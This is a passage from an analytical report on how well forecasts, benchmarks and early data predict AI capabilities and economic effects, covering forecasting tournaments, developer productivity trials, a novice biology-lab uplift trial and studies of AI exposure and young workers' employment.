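ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price, so a system can do well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus also looked at simple models that the benchmark's organisers had run both with and without the price. They scored about 51.5 without it, hardly better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Seeing the price raised their score to about 68, but copying it exactly would have scored 71.

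Dominus then tested 527 entrants against the market. 442 did significantly worse, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The correction is strict, since the only entrant to do significantly better would need a p-value below about 0.0001. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its standard in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for doing well on many of the same questions.

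The test was harder than Dominus describes. It scored entrants against the price on the day forecasts were due, not the price they were shown, which was ten days old and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077). Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat the older price, though some of them probably did so by luck.

Good Judgment's evidence that its forecasters beat markets is thin. It describes a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. It says superforecasters have consistently done better. In its main example, from September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year.

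Betting odds have also been hard to beat in sport. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* gives interim results from a Trinity College Dublin project that scored forecasts of 2026 World Cup matches against the odds. On average, AI agents, people and conventional statistical models all did worse than the odds, scoring −158, −725 and −2,322 points respectively. The gap between AI agents and people was smaller among those who predicted more than half of the matches.

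A forecaster that is less accurate than the market may still add useful information to the market price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used 1,610 prediction-market questions to test an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price alone, as in the example with two forecasters above. This was a backtest, so leaked information could have helped the system, although Alur and colleagues built a check for leaks. They also tested the system on 64 live markets, but Metaculus notes that this was too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

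### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus runs the fairest comparison between people and AI systems so far. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so the luck that helps a bot get picked doesn't also raise the team's score. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots can't copy them. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, unlike the superforecasters in ForecastBench.

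For a question with a fixed list of answers, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the correct answer and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means both gave the correct answer equal probability, and a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
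|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. The spring result is stronger evidence than ForecastBench's p-values that the teams are nearly equal, because they answered the same 99 questions and the interval rules out a large lead for either side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figures.

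The best individual forecasters are still people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helps a lot. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. This is possibly because the bots' errors are more independent than those of the professionals, who have already learned from each other before their forecasts are combined. Adding weak bots undid the gain, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

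These matches are weak evidence about human judgement without AI, because the professionals also use language models for research. The matches also cover only events a few months ahead. The professionals have three days to forecast, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period, so the bots sometimes see newer information.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, has attracted more attention but is weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, bots came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the first time a bot had won. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, yet it beat entries from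 four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

A Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck has a large effect on who wins. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Metaculus's users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup, and one win doesn't show that they were wrong. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict contests.

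Trading profits are harder still to interpret. A developer at Preseen used a bot to turn $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A gain that large is unlikely to be luck alone, but people who lost money with similar bots have less reason to report their results. Speed may also explain much of the gain, since a bot can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets while a person studies one.

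### Questions about AI itself

None of these contests shows which method forecasts AI best. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares trend extrapolation, human judgement and AI forecasters on the same questions about AI progress. Pimpale and colleagues compared formulas only with other formulas, and the tournaments in the previous section compared people mostly with other people. Metaculus's matches include some questions about AI, but Metaculus reports results by question type, not by subject.

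Pimpale and colleagues' formula and the AI Digest's readers both predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified for around the end of 2025, which allows a rough comparison. The formula's prediction was 6 points too high and the readers' was 7 points too high, although the readers had the advantage of knowing a higher starting score. One benchmark is far too little evidence to rank the methods.

AI forecasters' success on other topics may not carry over to questions about AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. It says that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The article is commentary and doesn't score a set of forecasts. Its evidence also has the same problem as the human record, because the surprises are correlated.

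The suggested cause is plausible, though. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice in a tournament where 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolve "no", but it could lead a bot to underestimate progress on a benchmark whose record rises every few months.

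Telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't solve this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what faster progress would imply for each one.

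## Do test results predict what AI does in practice?

Test results predict success on similar questions fairly well, but they have been a poor guide to how much AI helps with real work. In two randomised trials, experts expected AI to help far more than it did, whereas forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### Predicting success on a single task

An average score doesn't show which tasks a system can do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, another in fog, and two have no simple pattern of failure. Passengers could use the first two fairly safely by checking the route for winding roads or the forecast for fog, but they couldn't do this for the two without a simple pattern.

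In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in language models. They wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. They then tested 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question rated 4 on that scale, even if the question is easy in other respects.

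They trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings, the chance that the model would answer it correctly. They compared these programs with two others that worked from the question's text. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

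| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Fine-tuned language model | Simple word-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The choice of method made little difference on familiar tasks. The ratings predicted best on new benchmarks, but they still lost much of their accuracy, especially for reasoning models. Their accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the data, saying that their questions covered too few combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough for the best models. They haven't yet tested whether more varied questions would fix the problem.

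According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of this research, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure may come from confusing two measures. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not a share of correct predictions. Even if 88% is right, the baseline is high. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

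These results cover models up to about the start of 2025, and few of the questions required a model to act over many steps. Users also have to judge when to trust AI, and they may be bad at it. In one challenge that Zhou and colleagues cite, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes.

### Experienced programmers

The 19% slowdown mentioned at the start of this report comes from a METR trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

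The table shows what each group expected and what happened. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | One-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
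| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The experts knew how the study was designed, which projects it used and how much experience the developers had with AI. But the published evidence was misleading. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a simple web server, which resembles much of the text that models learn from. Studies in real workplaces had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code, which can increase without more work getting done.

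The developers' own estimates are more worrying for forecasters. Even just after doing the tasks, they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Surveys of how much faster workers think AI makes them could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes or distortions. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. They warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less room for AI to help, and only 44% had used Cursor before.

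### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the experiment's results are unreliable. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

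The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. This could make the experiment underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps, the experiment will show a saving of only about 7%.

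METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than it measured. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore probably out of date, although the size of the change since then is unknown. The developers' original forecast of a 24% time saving falls within the later interval for the returning developers, so they may have been right about the effect of AI coding tools but too early by a year or less.

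METR is changing the design of its study because more data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. If a thousand developers all held back the tasks best suited to AI, the study would give a precise estimate of AI's effect on only the remaining tasks.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Another trial tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little experience of such work up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that someone could use to cause harm.

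Language models had outperformed experts on several written biology tests, which suggested that AI would help people a lot. That prediction has been right for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates that occurred, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

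Finer measures suggested a modest benefit, just as finer scores can show progress that an all-or-nothing benchmark misses. Among the people with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

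Part of the gap between 1.4 and 4.16 comes from how many people succeed without AI. If 55% do, even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. But most people failed the harder laboratory tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, and AI made no clear difference there.

Part of the reason is that people didn't use the models as effectively as they could have. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never gave a model an image to examine. Models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice mistakes that an expert would catch. Practice alone may not be enough, since people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle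 cells by watching someone do it.

### What forecasters expected from the biology trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
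|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest away. The virologists came closest on the ratio, which measures how much AI helps. They seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner more than they overestimated AI. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, though, and in percentage points the superforecasters expected a slightly smaller gain than the virologists.

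The errors may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects measured in social science experiments. Someone predicting the next trial could correct for this tendency without learning anything about the models.

After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about one more success than in 2025. The forecast may be too low, because the models have improved a great deal. If METR's trend since 2023 held, the time horizon of the best models grew about 2.6 times in the six months between the last laboratory session and the publication of the results. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the trial is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with AI now.

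The forecasters also used the trial as an early indicator of harm. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. So they expected a fivefold difference in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

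### More code, but not as many more products

Company records can show whether faster work on individual tasks leads to more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually check before accepting. Developers' output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

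Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. If these figures and the doubling cover the same period, people were still reviewing about 60% more pull requests than before. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of the same size to go from a person's first review to acceptance.

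It's unclear how much of the delay came from faults in the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. At the company, reviewers left more comments on AI-written code but did not ask for more rounds of revision. They may have been more careful with it.

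Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap between coding activity and results. AI raised activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

This would be expected if writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total work per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases could rise by only 56%, because people would still have to do the other 64% of the work.

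The 36% in this example is an assumption that makes the two published figures fit, and there are other explanations. Some of the extra code may be worth little, or it may belong to unfinished products, in which case releases will catch up. To predict releases from a coding benchmark, a forecaster would need to know how the rest of the work is organised, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Companies can also remove a bottleneck. Late in the study, He and colleagues' company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for many of them. Findings about slow human review could go out of date quickly, even if the models don't improve. But the number of accepted changes would then be a worse measure of useful work, because fewer people would be checking them.

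### Research without an answer key

Tests of AI research ability mostly use problems that a program can score, such as making a model train faster. AI agents have beaten human experts on some of these problems. Forecasters can also predict the scores. For example, AI Digest's readers predicted RE-Bench scores almost exactly in 2025. But researchers also have to choose which question to pursue, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when an approach has failed.

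In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for running the model. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

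The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

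Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous review would avoid these biases, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that got in.

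Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. So the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or one way of running it. The result could still be outdated soon, and they plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

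## Can effects on jobs, adoption and revenue be forecast from early figures?

Early figures have helped identify which workers AI might affect, but they have been a poor guide to the size of the effects. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI use and revenue would grow, though they were right to expect little visible change so far in GDP and total employment. Trials like those in the previous section measure how AI affects participants. To forecast effects across the economy, researchers usually start by scoring occupations on how much AI might affect them.

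### How researchers score occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations to reach their 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They judged whether some occupations could be fully automated, then extended those judgements to the rest based on the skills each occupation requires. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* argues that this overstates the risk, because occupations labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. A later method described by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, produced an estimate of only 10%.

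Newer scores are built from tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, used descriptions of work from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. The most common version of the score, called β, gives full weight to tasks where the model alone would be enough and half weight to tasks where it would need extra software.

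Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. The model alone could speed up three of them, and it could speed up another four with extra software. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. It would be 0.3 if those tasks didn't count and 0.7 if they counted fully, so the score depends heavily on the weight. A score of 0.5 also doesn't show whether AI will replace the workers or make them more productive, and *GPTs are GPTs* explicitly leaves that question open.

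Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues that gave the same instructions to three newer models. The models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

Predictions of which workers are most at risk have also changed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that older scores, including Frey and Osborne's, were higher for badly paid occupations, while newer scores that focus on AI are higher for well-paid ones, with wage correlations of 0.27 to 0.54. A retraining programme based on the 2013 scores would therefore have served very different people from one based on the 2023 scores.

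### Tests against employment records

In the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, Georgieff and Milanez tested the older scores by comparing risk ratings for 2012 with later employment in 21 countries. By 2019, employment had grown by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Higher risk ratings therefore went with slower growth, but not with a fall in employment. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall.

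This gap doesn't prove that the ratings were useful for forecasting. Some high-risk occupations may already have been growing slowly before 2012, in which case projecting their past growth forward might have predicted the gap just as well.

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested many scores against unemployment-benefit records from every US state for 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months, the best single score explained 10.7%, and all the scores together explained 29.1%. Adding all the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and date raised the variation explained from 57.9% to 76.2%.

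That is a large improvement, but it wasn't a forecast, because some of the scores came out in 2018 or 2019, near the end of the period. The combination also included general descriptions of jobs, such as how much routine manual work they involve, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI. Unemployment in 2020 depended heavily on which workplaces the pandemic closed.

Exposure scores predict AI use only weakly. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several scores and compared the result with American workers' own reports of their AI use in 2024. The correlation was 0.22, so the combined score accounted for about 5% of the variation in reported use. The correlation is low partly because exposure is about what workers could do with AI, while records of use show what they are doing now, a distinction made in *Jobs'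 AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026).

### The gap among young workers

The best-known test of the newer scores is a series of studies from Stanford. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' β score and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

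Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones, and total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

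The scores were much less useful for predicting what would happen to a particular occupation. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed fifth of occupations and about 30% of the most exposed fifth. If both groups contain the same number of occupations, predicting growth in the first and decline in the second would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 55% for predicting decline in both.

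The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened since the first version of the study. It came from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. It appeared where people mostly used the AI model Claude to automate tasks, but not where they mostly used it to assist with their work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are not an estimate of AI's effect. In a sample of firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halved the gap to about 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, controlling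 for education would hide some of its effect.

The pandemic makes it hard to choose a starting point for measuring changes in employment. Employment in occupations exposed to AI rose in 2020 and 2021, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, the negative link between exposure and employment across all workers disappeared when those two years were left out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it.

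### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could also explain why companies hire fewer young people, because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work remotely. Remote work affects many of the same occupations as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and to remote work.

The study used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, analysed separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 between occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When both were included in the same analysis, remote work still predicted a fall, but the estimate for AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

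Timing also suggests that remote work was the cause, at least at first. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. Few companies used AI for some time after that. *You're (not) Hired*, by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, found that hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. An immediate fall is hard to attribute to a tool that almost no company was using, so this finding is weaker support for the Stanford result than it appears.

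Lambert and Schindler's result conflicts with one of the Stanford checks. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted all young employees at firms that use ADP, up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, with data ending in 2025.

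A correlation of 0.77 also makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate with any method. If the ordinary correlation is about as high as the rank correlation, estimating the separate effects takes about 2.5 times as many occupations as it would if the two causes were unrelated, and there are only several hundred occupations to study. Errors in the AI scores could also make some of AI's effect look like an effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler concluded from simulations that the errors would have to be implausibly large to do this, but scores that change by a factor of 3.6 with the rater may contain very large errors.

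### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect in the official US household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates normally rises by nearly two percentage points in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no unusual spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

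This is consistent with the Stanford result. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and the ADP records show young people's employment growing in jobs less exposed to AI. The household survey also covers few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Graduate unemployment has risen only slightly. The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment* reports that the rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64% of the rise, or about 0.4 percentage points, to remote work. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

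### What would separate AI from remote work

The two explanations predict different results in cases where AI and remote work don't go together.

| Case | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs that people do in person | Junior hiring falls | Junior hiring holds up |
| Remote jobs with little exposure to AI | Junior hiring holds up | Junior hiring falls |
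| Firms that bring staff back to the office | Junior hiring stays low | Junior hiring recovers |
| Firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms with the same remote-work policy | Adopters hire fewer juniors | Little difference |

Lambert and Schindler found that, among firms with similar mixes of occupations, those that advertised more remote jobs in 2021–2022 went on to hire a smaller share of juniors. Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and those that don't are harder to interpret, because adopters may already differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing.

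The widening of the Stanford gap is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it seems, because headcounts respond slowly to changes in hiring. If firms hired everyone at 22 and people left the age group at 26, a single, lasting 20% cut in hiring would reduce the number of young employees by 5% after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four. The gap would widen for four years even though hiring had not changed since the initial cut. Real workers change jobs more often, which would shorten the delay. Hiring rates would show more quickly whether the cause is still getting stronger.

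### Why early adoption doesn't reveal the final level

Forecasters often expect adoption to follow an S-shaped curve:

share of users = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the final level, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L. While adoption is far below L, the formula is close to L·e^(−rt₀)·e^(rt), which is exponential growth. We can estimate r and the product L·e^(−rt₀) from early data, but not L itself, because a low final level that adoption approaches soon gives nearly the same early figures as a high one that takes longer.

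These two made-up curves both start at 1%. One has a final level of 30% and a growth rate of 0.85 a year, and the other has a final level of 90% and a growth rate of 0.8.

| Year | Final level 30% | Final level 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 30% | 87% |

After three years they differ by less than a percentage point, a gap that an ordinary survey could easily miss. More precise surveys would help, but the final level becomes clear only once growth starts to slow.

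The main US figures on AI adoption come from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports the earliest figure, which is that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so a forecaster who fits one curve to the whole series may mistake the effect of the new wording for growth in adoption. On a single version of the question, the share later rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

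Curves with final levels of 30% and 90% can both pass through 18% and 22%. Two years after reaching 22%, the first would be at 28% and the second at 37%. The final level could also change if AI becomes more useful, since a curve fitted to data from the chatbots of 2023 cannot account for the agents of 2026.

Adoption forecasts also depend on how adoption is defined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, but a worker who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user. AI assisted with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The share of firms using AI could therefore level off while use inside those firms is still growing quickly.

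### Forecasts of use, revenue and GDP

Some forecasts of these effects have already resolved or been overtaken. Todd gives the figures below, including forecasts from the LEAP panel and the scenario *AI 2027*. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Target | Forecast | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
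| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, on Epoch AI's count |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

All three forecasts were too low. The superforecasters' figure can't be scored finally until December, but revenue would have to fall for it to be right. Forecasts can also be too high. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 and thinks that may prove too high.

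Events have moved more slowly overall than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the leading company's revenue was about 70% higher than the scenario predicted. So even someone who knew how capable the models would be could have badly misjudged how much customers would pay for them.

Correct forecasts of GDP and employment are weak evidence of skill, because predicting no change would have worked equally well. AI revenue can also grow rapidly without noticeably changing the GDP trend. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue would equal about 0.3% of it, even if all that revenue counted as US output.

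Total employment is also slow to show effects on small groups. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations at the start. A 19% shortfall among that 57% would lower total employment by about 1% at most, and employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Someone who waited for AI to affect national employment figures could therefore miss a large change for people starting their careers.

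### Are present uses a guide to later effects?

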